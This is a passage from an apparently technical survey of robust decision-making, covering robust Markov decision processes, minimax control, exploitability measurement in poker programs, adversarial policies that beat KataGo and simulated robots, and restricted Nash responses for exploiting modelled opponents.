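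The usual iterative method fails too, because without rectangularity no update shrinks the error at every step, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. Some restricted models of shared causes remain manageable. In one, called r-rectangular, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. Such a set always has a deterministic optimal policy, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

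### Choosing once or at every step

It also matters whether the adversary chooses the model once or can change it during play. Grand-Clément shows this with an example that amounts to a fork in a road. One branch leads to a good site with a reward of 1, the other leads to a bad site with a reward of 0, and both lead back to the fork. The agent does not know which branch is which, and the discount factor γ is, say, 0.9.

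If the adversary assigns the branches once, the agent can pick one at random on the first visit, see where it leads, and go to the good site from then on. This earns γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)), or 4.29. The best stationary policy chooses each branch with probability 1/2 and earns half of γ/(1 − γ²), or 2.37. If the adversary can reassign the branches before every visit, what the agent learned on earlier visits doesn't help, and 2.37 is the most it can guarantee. If the adversary can decide where a branch leads after the agent has chosen it, the adversary will always send the agent to the bad site, so the guarantee falls to zero. An (s,a)-rectangular model of the fork gives this last result.

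Fixing the model does not always leave the planner something to learn. Suppose the adversary may also choose a road system in which each branch leads to the good site with probability one half. The adversary then makes that choice once, and no policy can earn more than 2.37. In general, Wiesemann and colleagues' results show that a stationary policy is optimal if the uncertainty set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and the adversary's choices in different states are independent.

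Iyengar calls rectangularity "particularly troublesome" when play has no fixed end, but considers its effects minor if the agent must use a stationary policy. Once that policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, which has a stationary solution, so changing the model during play does the agent no extra harm. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies robust MDPs by what the agent and the adversary can each base their choices on, and shows when a Bellman equation holds.

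### When a robust policy must randomise

At the fork, an agent that always takes the same branch can end up at the bad site every time, while one that flips a coin reaches the good site half the time on average, whichever branch leads there. Randomising helps because the uncertainty links the two actions, so if one branch is bad, the other must be good. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary's choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), Wiesemann and colleagues showed that an optimal policy for such sets may have to randomise and can be found in polynomial time. In the earlier example, only the risky action was uncertain, so randomising could not improve the worst case.

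The optimal probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards in which the agent should take the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. An ordinary linear programme with rational inputs always has a rational solution, so it could not produce this policy exactly. Grand-Clément also notes that a randomised policy can be hard to justify to the people who must use it, such as when the actions are medical treatments.

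### What robustness costs under the nominal model

Maximin gives no special weight to the planner's best estimate. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that it can therefore produce policies that are mediocre under every model, and that the result depends heavily on an uncertainty set that planners often choose ad hoc. They instead maximise a weighted sum,

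λ × (nominal value) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case value),

for every λ between 0 and 1. The resulting policies form a frontier, on which neither value can rise unless the other falls.

For the safe and risky actions, the sum is 5 + x(3λ − 1), so the planner should always take the risky action if λ is above 1/3 and never if it is below. The frontier is a straight line between the two pure policies, and each extra unit of nominal value lowers the worst-case value by half a unit. The minimax-regret policy lies on this line, four-fifths of the way towards the risky end.

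If only the rewards are uncertain and their ranges are independent across states, Xu and Mannor's algorithm can compute the whole frontier. It first solves a linear programme for λ = 0. As λ rises, the optimal solution changes at only a finite number of points, and the algorithm moves from one solution to the next.

Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it ages, with uncertain running costs and a known replacement cost. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, had a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy had a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Full protection therefore raised the nominal cost and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12% each. They also simulated each policy 300 times with running costs drawn uniformly from their ranges. Policies close to the nominal optimum did well on average, but they did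 worse under measures that heavily penalised unusually high costs. This is a single small example, so the percentages are weak evidence about other problems.

Uncertain transitions make the trade-off harder to compute, because the best action can depend on how the agent reached a state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the agent must choose between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. On one route, the agent reaches this choice only in the worst case, so it should take the 5. On the other route, it always reaches the choice. If nominal and worst-case payoffs have equal weight, the gamble then scores 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10, so the agent should gamble. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaces the single uncertainty set with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. This uses more of what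 the planner knows, and under mild conditions the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

### Learning which uncertainty set is right

A robust MDP takes the uncertainty set as given. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that starts with many candidate sets and must learn from experience which to rely on. Each hypothesis assigns to every action a convex set of probability distributions over the agent's observations. If a hypothesis is true, nature must choose from its sets, but can choose differently each round and react to the agent's past actions. Their example is a household robot that can predict how objects move much better than how people will behave.

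The benchmark is the maximin payoff of a true hypothesis. Let f(a) be the worst expected reward for action a under that hypothesis. Over T rounds, the regret is

T × (max over a of f(a)) − expected total reward,

taken for the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. Suppose that under one hypothesis the risky action succeeds with probability 0.4 to 0.9, and under another with probability 0.6 to 0.9. Their maximin payoffs are 5 and 6. If the second is true, an agent with low regret must come to average at least about 6 a round. It can do better when nature is not hostile. If the success probability is always 0.9 and the agent's list includes that exact hypothesis, the average must approach at least 9.

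Appel and Kosoy avoid the usual benchmark in adversarial reinforcement learning, the best action in hindsight. They cite an earlier proof that regret against this benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust MDPs.

Their algorithm forecasts the result of each action and uses the forecasts to choose actions. The forecaster works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning indefinitely, so the total error stays small. The bettor against overestimates is needed because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, a hypothesis that only guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 does not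 rule out a forecast of 0.9 when the actual reward is always 0.8.

To choose actions, the algorithm considers the hypotheses that fit its current forecasts to within a tolerance ε. It picks action probabilities that make the largest possible shortfall under those hypotheses as small as it can. Appel and Kosoy call this shortfall the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), and prove that

regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

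where α bounds the total overestimate of reward, δ is a small probability that the forecaster's guarantees fail, and ε² is the bound on the forecasts' average error. An action that looks poor may still be worth taking if it would separate hypotheses that recommend different actions.

For robust MDPs played in episodes, the regret is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the episode length, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The previous bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), though one factor of H comes from scaling rewards differently. Under the new bound, halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes instead of eight. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants, it is lower only once T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes with ten states and two actions.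 The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T.

### Controlling an unknown system without probing

An agent that doesn't know its surroundings might try an action just to see what happens. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, analyses a simple control problem in which such probing makes the worst case worse. The controller tries to keep a quantity x near zero, where

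xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, starting from x₀ = 0.

Here u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1, which the adversary chooses at every step. The adversary also chooses a constant a, and the controller knows only that a lies between −Δ and Δ. The cost is the peak, the largest size x reaches.

Ho proves that the lowest peak a controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ. To see why no controller can do better, suppose Δ = 5. The adversary first pushes x at least 1 away from zero. Because a was multiplied by zero in this step, the controller learns nothing about a and must choose its next input without knowing a's sign. The adversary then picks a = 5 or a = −5, whichever moves x in the same direction as that input, and adds another push of 1 in that direction. The peak is therefore at least 6.

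The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of a that are consistent with its observations. It assumes that a is the midpoint of that interval and sets u to cancel a xₜ. Since the disturbance is at most 1, each observation narrows a to an interval of width 2/|xₜ|, so larger deviations narrow it more. Ho proves that the width of the remaining interval times |xₜ| never exceeds 2Δ, which keeps the next deviation at or below 1 + Δ. In the example, the controller infers from the jump to 6 that a is exactly 5, and then keeps x between −1 and 1.

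Suppose the controller begins with a probe of size 0.5. The adversary pushes in the same direction, so x reaches 1.5, but the controller has still learned nothing about a. On the next step x can reach 5 × 1.5 + 1 = 8.5. In general, a first probe of size η raises the guaranteed peak by at least ηΔ, because the unknown a can multiply the probe before the controller learns anything from it.

A controller that experiments for a while and then fixes its estimate does even worse. For Δ of at least 1, its worst-case peak is at least 1 + 2Δ, or 11 in the example. If its test inputs never exceed 1 while x is zero, the adversary can cancel them exactly. The controller must then fix its estimate without having learned anything, and the adversary can choose an a that makes x grow without limit.

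A controller still has to learn a when Δ is 1 or more, since no fixed linear rule works for every possible a. It can do so only because a stays constant. If the adversary could change a at every step, no controller could guarantee a finite peak. Ho's exact result covers a single quantity, and Ho conjectures that with n quantities the peak grows roughly as Δⁿ.

The case against probing depends on measuring cost by the peak, because nothing done later can lower a peak that has already occurred. If the cost is instead the sum of x² over time, a brief probe that adds a lot to the sum at first can still reduce the total by making later deviations smaller. Ho cites 2025 work by Rantzer showing that optimal minimax policies can explore under accumulated quadratic costs, even when inputs carry no penalty.

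Ho's controller can do badly by such a measure. With Δ = 5, suppose a = 1 and the adversary pushes x to 1/6 and then does nothing. Because the deviation stays at 1/6, each observation narrows a only to the interval from −5 to 7, which rules out nothing. The controller keeps using the estimate a = 0 and never acts. The peak deviation is small, but the sum of squares grows by 1/36 at every step, while a controller given the true value of a would have removed the deviation after one step.

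## Measuring how exploitable a policy is

Measuring exploitability requires finding a best response to the policy, or something close to it. For the guard, this takes one line of arithmetic per gate. In a game tree small enough for a computer to visit every position, one pass through the tree is enough. In larger games, researchers have to use a strong attacker that may not be the best possible one.

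### The exact best-response pass

The policy under test stays fixed while the computation works backwards from the end points of the tree.

1. At an end point, multiply the responder's payoff by the probability that chance and the fixed policy lead there.
2. Where chance or the fixed policy acts, add up the values of the branches.
3. Where the responder acts, add up each action's values over all positions in the information set, then keep the action with the highest total.

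The order within the last step matters. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, calling a bet with the queen is worth −1/6 and folding is worth −1/4, so the best response calls. If the computation chose an action separately for each position, it would fold against the king and call against the jack, for a total of 0. A player couldn't do that without seeing the opponent's card, so the computed exploitability would be too high.

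In large games the value is often unknown as well. But if the players swap seats after every hand, the value of a pair of hands is zero. The exploitability is then the best responder's average winnings over the two seats:

ex(σ) = ½ [u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂)],

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the policy's play in each seat and b₂(σ₁) and b₁(σ₂) are the best responses from the opposite seat.

A single pass sounds cheap, but in limit hold'em it would take about ten years, even at three billion game states a second.

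### A faster pass for limit hold'em

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) combined four speedups to cut the time needed to compute a best response to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors.

The first is to walk through a tree containing only the public events, which are the bets and the shared cards. At each point, the computation passes down a list of probabilities, one for each possible hand of the fixed policy, and returns a list of values, one for each possible hand of the responder. It therefore looks up the policy once per public situation instead of once for each of the responder's possible hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the pass about 110 times faster.

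When play ends, only the ranking of the hands matters. The program sorts the hands from weakest to strongest and moves up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent holds a weaker or stronger hand. The opponent can't hold either of the responder's cards, so for each card the program subtracts the probability of the hands that contain it. This subtracts the responder's own hand twice, so the program adds it back once. The calculation is exact and takes about an eighth as long as comparing every pair of hands.

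Suits are also interchangeable until later cards distinguish them, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, the 24,570 subgames that begin with the second betting round don't depend on each other, so separate processors can solve them.

The table shows the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. For comparison, always calling loses 1,163 mb/h to a best response, and always raising loses 3,698.

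| Program | Exploitability (mb/h) | Result against Rockhopper (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 |

Rockhopper won the elimination event although it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO, whose designers had accepted higher exploitability to win more from weak opponents, won the event for total winnings.

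The new method also exposed a problem with solving simplified games. As CFR ran longer on the same simplified game, the policy's exploitability in the full game fell at first and then slowly rose. Its exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, so researchers who could compute only that figure would have seen steady progress.

### Local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the competition's version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. An exact pass is out of the question. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead built an attacker that looks one action ahead. It can query the policy's action probabilities for every hand, and after each action it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the opponent holds each one. It then values each possible bet a as

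U(a) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)].

Here f is the probability that the opponent folds, w is the attacker's chance of winning if the opponent doesn't fold, and c is the amount the attacker must add to match the last bet. The formula assumes nobody bets again.

Suppose the pot is 10, the attacker faces no bet, and he would win 60% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If he bets 10 and the opponent folds the weakest 40% of her hands, his chance of winning against the rest might fall to 50%. Betting is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7, so he bets.

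This attacker follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, sometimes a loose one. Against a player who always calls, the best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the cards and then betting everything if it is the favourite. Local best response won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds, it won 49.

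They tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The highest bounds they found ranged from 3,302 to 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folds every hand loses 750, far less than any of the four would lose to its worst-case opponent. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 thousandths of one another in their matches. Most of the weakness came from treating different hands as the same. The attacker could win most of these amounts with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

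A fifth program distinguished every hand but had planned for only those four actions. Local best response restricted to the same actions lost 536 to it, although a full best response with those actions would have won 90. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403, so its earlier loss did not indicate how safe the program was.

### Learned attackers

Local best response requires listing every hand the opponent could hold. A more general method trains a learning algorithm, the attacker, against the fixed policy, the victim, until it finds a way to win. Littman tested his soccer policies this way. The attacker's results again give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

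In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The attacker, playing as the blocker, trained for less than 3% as long as the runner and could observe only the runner's actions. It never learned to stand up and lay on the ground in contorted positions, yet the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

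To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, although it lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker. The attacker had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the attacker's wins.

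The attacks worked less well on four-legged robots with fewer joints, which suggested that policies with more inputs are easier to attack. However, *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that such attacks also succeed in simple settings where the victim has few inputs and sees the full state.

### The attacks on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so better players might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. They used the network to predict KataGo's replies, and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

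One attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. The version with the rule won 456 and 461 games in two sets of 1,000 against the original, so the rule may have made KataGo slightly weaker.

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the repaired program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. At ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer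 hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. If the players alternate colours, the value of Go is 0.5 wins per game, so a 97.3% loss rate means an exploitability of at least 0.47 wins per game, out of a possible 0.5.

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

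### Defences and their cost in playing strength

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own.

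| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
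| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick. KataGo gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker and from the one that had won 65% to KataGo's training data. The attackers' win rates fell to 0% and 3%, but a new attacker that used a bigger ring soon won 75% of its games.

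For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. This made new attacks harder at high search levels. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% at 65,536.

KataGo's developer had suggested that large rings might be hard for it to judge because its convolutional network builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program had the same weakness, so they suspect that self-play training causes it instead.

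Some of these defences made the programs weaker in ordinary games. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from, with both searching 4,096 positions per move. The vision transformer was slower to train and weaker for the same amount of search.

Gleave and colleagues also found that training against an attacker weakened play against normal opponents in the robot game. A runner trained only against the attacker lost the ability to beat a normal blocker. Another runner, trained against both, lost about 10% of games to the attacker but 57% to the normal blocker, about nine percentage points more than before. New attackers then beat both runners by lying on the ground and tripping them. In Go, Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental trade-off between strength and robustness, so better training might avoid the drop in strength there.

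### What training against an attacker guarantees

Under strict conditions, training against an attacker provably limits how exploitable the learner's average policy is. Suppose the attacker plays an exact best response to the learner's current policy in every round. The attacker could not have done better over those rounds with any fixed policy, so it has no regret. As shown earlier, the exploitabilities of the two players' average policies have the same sum as their average regrets. So if the learner's average regret is ε, its average policy is ε-safe. CFR-BR, the poker program described earlier, relies on this reasoning.

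If every attacker falls short of a best response by at most δ, the average policy is still (ε + δ)-safe. In Go, however, nobody knows δ. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on. The ninth attacker beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Without that result, the earlier failures could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The proof also covers only the average policy, while the team tested a single network from the final round.

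In practice, such training protects a program against the attackers it has met and may increase the computing needed to find new ones. Each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster attack methods, training against varied populations of opponents, and defences that keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness.

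### How easy the worst case is to find

Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) object in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* that exploitability ignores how hard the worst case is to find. One policy might lose heavily whenever the opponent makes a particular opening move, while another loses the same amount only to a single elaborate plan. The two are equally exploitable, but an opponent is much more likely to stumble on the first weakness. The paper also cites an experiment in Leduc hold'em in which exploitability correlated only weakly with tournament rank. The coefficient was 0.15 when the ranking used total winnings and 0.30 when the weakest policy dropped out after each round.

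They propose measuring a policy x against a response function f, a rule for how an opponent reacts to it:

v_f(x) = u(x, f(x)).

If f is a best response, this is the usual worst case. A weaker f can rank policies differently. Suppose a smuggler watches for one night and then uses whichever gate the guard left open. A guard who always stands at A loses 1. A guard who stands at A with probability 0.6 loses less against this smuggler, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.84, although his worst case is higher, at 1.2 instead of 1. Davis and colleagues recommend using several response functions of increasing strength, because a single one may not distinguish two policies.

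Their algorithm, CFR-f, trains a policy with CFR against an opponent who responds according to f. They prove that its average policy approaches the highest possible v_f if the opponent never gains by responding to the wrong policy. An opponent who picks the best option from a limited list meets this condition.

The algorithm was tested in Leduc hold'em with an opponent that uses UCT, a search method that plays out sample games. With no samples this opponent plays at random, and with more samples it approaches a best response. The opponent doesn't meet the condition in the proof, but the method still worked. Policies trained against an opponent with a given number of samples won more than a near-minimax policy did against opponents with that many samples or fewer. The trained policies lost only a little to the near-minimax policy, but they were highly exploitable, and opponents with far more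 samples beat them.

The main reply to the objection is that an adaptive opponent keeps searching, and that last result supports it. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without the complete policy could win even the 135 mb/h available against the least exploitable program of 2010. Davis and colleagues make a similar point about policies that stay private. KataGo's history suggests more caution. Many people had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. Once they published it, other people used it to beat several top Go programs. Keeping a program private would not have been enough, because the attack also worked against programs that the attacker had never trained on.

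To account for the search, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring exploitability by the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Winning half the games takes at most the computing used to train the victim, since a copy of the victim would win half. Finding an attack that takes less computing lowers this upper limit, but the true minimum could be lower still.

If an agent learns during play, its exploitability changes as it learns, so testing it once beforehand is not enough. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) tested an adaptive agent against two opponents in simulated robot contests. The agent learned to beat a fixed opponent while a second opponent trained continuously to exploit the agent's latest policy. They report that the agent could adapt to the fixed opponent and remain hard for the second to exploit. They did this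 by keeping the agent's model of its opponent close to a varied set of opponents from earlier training.

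## Trading safety for gain against a modelled opponent

A player who has watched an opponent for long enough can build a model of her, an estimate of how often she takes each action in each situation. The best response to the model may be very easy to exploit, while a minimax policy ignores the model altogether. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed a compromise. The player sets a limit ε on exploitability, and among the policies within that limit picks the one that earns the most against the model m:

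maximise u(x, m) subject to ex(x) ≤ ε.

The result is called an ε-safe best response. It is the minimax policy that does best against the model when ε is zero, and the ordinary best response when ε is large enough.

Suppose the guard models his opponent as the careless smuggler, who uses gate A one time in ten. With a limit of 0.3, the guard can stand at A with probability 0.65 instead of 0.75, which cuts his expected loss from 0.75 to 0.69.

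In a small game, the limit on exploitability is one linear inequality per opponent action, so linear programming finds the policy. McCracken and Bowling did this for rock-paper-scissors, with a limit that changed from round to round. Johanson and colleagues considered the method infeasible even for moderately sized games and looked for one that could use existing game solvers.

### The restricted Nash response

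Their method changes the game instead of restricting the player's policies. Before each hand, a random draw hidden from the player decides how the opponent will play. With probability p she must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise she can play as she likes. The player's equilibrium policy in this modified game is the p-restricted Nash response to the model. It is a minimax policy of the original game when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

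Johanson and colleagues give the example of a player who has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The modified game is still a two-player game that counterfactual regret minimisation can solve. Computing each response in their hold'em experiments took less than a day on one processor.

They also proved that every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response for some ε. Let x be the restricted Nash response for some p between 0 and 1, let y be the opponent's equilibrium policy for the hands she plays freely, and let ε be the exploitability of x.

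1. The opponent can't affect the hands in which she must follow the model, so y only has to do well in the free ones. It is therefore a best response to x, and u(x, y) = v − ε.
2. The player can't tell the two kinds of hand apart, so x is a best response to the combination. For any other policy x′,
 p u(x, m) + (1 − p) u(x, y) ≥ p u(x′, m) + (1 − p) u(x′, y).
3. If x′ is also ε-safe, it earns at least v − ε against every opponent, including y. So u(x′, y) ≥ u(x, y).
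4. In the free hands, x′ does at least as well as x. If it also earned more against the model, the inequality in step 2 would fail. So u(x, m) ≥ u(x′, m).

The exploitability of a policy x depends only on x, so a wrong model of the opponent can reduce the player's winnings but can't raise the policy's exploitability above the calculated ε.

The value of p sets a price on safety. If gain means u(x, m) − v, the restricted Nash response maximises

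p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability,

which has the same form as Xu and Mannor's weighted sum of nominal and worst-case values. The player accepts up to p/(1 − p) units of extra exploitability for each extra unit of gain. That is 1 unit when p is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. A minimax policy has no exploitability and never a negative gain, so the weighted sum for the best policy can't be negative either. The exploitability of the response is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times its gain, a bound that Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, state explicitly.

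### The guard's straight frontier

Each unit the guard gains adds 5 units of exploitability, so the response departs from the minimax policy at p = 5/6, the same threshold as before. The table shows how the smuggler's free choices produce this result.

| p | How often the free smuggler uses A | How often A is used overall | Guard's probability of standing at A | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
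| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 1 | 0.25 | anything from 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

As p rises, the free smuggler uses A more often to make up for the nights when he must follow the model. He still uses A a quarter of the time overall, so the guard gains nothing by favouring B. Above 5/6, the smuggler can't make up the difference even by always using A on his free nights, so the guard does best by always standing at B.

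The frontier between gain and exploitability is thus a straight line, and the solution jumps from one end to the other at p = 5/6. That value allows every point on the line, so a guard who wants a policy in between has to choose ε directly.

### Curved frontiers in larger games

The guard can exploit the careless smuggler only by moving from A to B, but a poker player may find hundreds of weaknesses in an opponent, some of which can be exploited with little added risk. As p rises, the restricted Nash response first adds the gains that carry the least risk for their size, so the frontier starts steep and then flattens. It can never steepen, because mixing two policies gives the average of their gains and at most the average of their exploitabilities.

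Johanson and colleagues plotted the frontier against two poker programs, PsOpti4 and A80, and found that giving up a small part of the gain greatly reduced exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a similar result in Leduc hold'em, for an opponent who deviates from equilibrium play at many decision points. At p = 0.5, the response captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The frontier varied considerably between opponents, so no single value of p is suitable for all of them.

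A simpler compromise is to toss a biased coin before each hand and play either the best response or a minimax policy. In the guard's game this gives the same straight line, but in Leduc it was much more exploitable. Li and Huang compared their program, which adjusts p during play, with a coin-toss version that used the same opponent model and the same p. The coin-toss version had an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand, against 0.15 for the restricted response.

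### Results in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted Nash responses to the seven programs for which they had built best responses, choosing p so that each response was exploitable for close to 100 mb/h. They then played each response against all seven programs and CFR5, their near-equilibrium program. The table gives winnings in mb/h.

| Target program | CFR5 against target | Best response against target | Best response's worst result | Restricted response against target | Restricted response's worst result |
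|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 |

Against A60, the restricted response won 582 mb/h, compared with 2,170 for the best response. This was over six times what CFR5 won, and it closed about a quarter of the 2,077 mb/h gap between CFR5 and the best response. The restricted response's worst result was a loss of 45 mb/h to CFR5, while the best response lost 701 to A80.

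Against S1239, the restricted response won slightly more than the best response. This is possible because Johanson and colleagues computed both from a recorded model, and a best response also exploits quirks of the model that the real program lacks. The restricted response also carried over better to a similar opponent. The restricted response built for S1399 beat S1239 by 105 mb/h, 6 less than the one built for S1239. For the best responses, the same comparison gave a drop of 31 mb/h.

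The winnings come from full hold'em, but the exploitability figures come from a simplified game with 6.45 billion states. The figures for the full game are probably well above 100, since even the least exploitable of the 2010 competition programs had an exploitability of 135 there.

Restricted responses are also of limited use without the right model. Averaged over all eight opponents, the seven restricted responses won between 43 and 78 mb/h, and three of them did worse than CFR5, which won 56. To test a more realistic case, Johanson and colleagues gave an adaptive program four responses and let it choose among them according to their past winnings. It played 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs, BluffBot and Monash, that had not been used to build the responses. The adaptive program won more than CFR5 when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose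 among best responses.

### When the data are sparse

Johanson and colleagues based their models on up to five million hands. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) examined what happens with less data. Their opponent resembled Orange, a program that played close to equilibrium but too aggressively, and no policy in their simplified game could win more than 28 mb/h from it.

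Even with a million observed hands, raising p made restricted Nash responses win more from the model but eventually less from the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses both easier to exploit and less profitable. A million hands of the program playing against itself were useless for building a restricted response, because they left large parts of the game unobserved. The researchers got better data by having the program play against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and chooses between calling and raising at random.

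Part of the problem is that the model had to predict play in situations the researchers never observed. It assumed that the opponent would always call there, so the response learned to exploit calls that the real opponent might never make. If they had seen a situation only twice, the recorded frequencies could be far from the true ones. A single p gives these unreliable predictions the same weight as predictions based on thousands of observations.

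The data-biased response gives each information set I its own weight, P(I), which depends on the number of observations there. The opponent in the modified game takes action a with probability

P(I) × model(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) × free(I, a),

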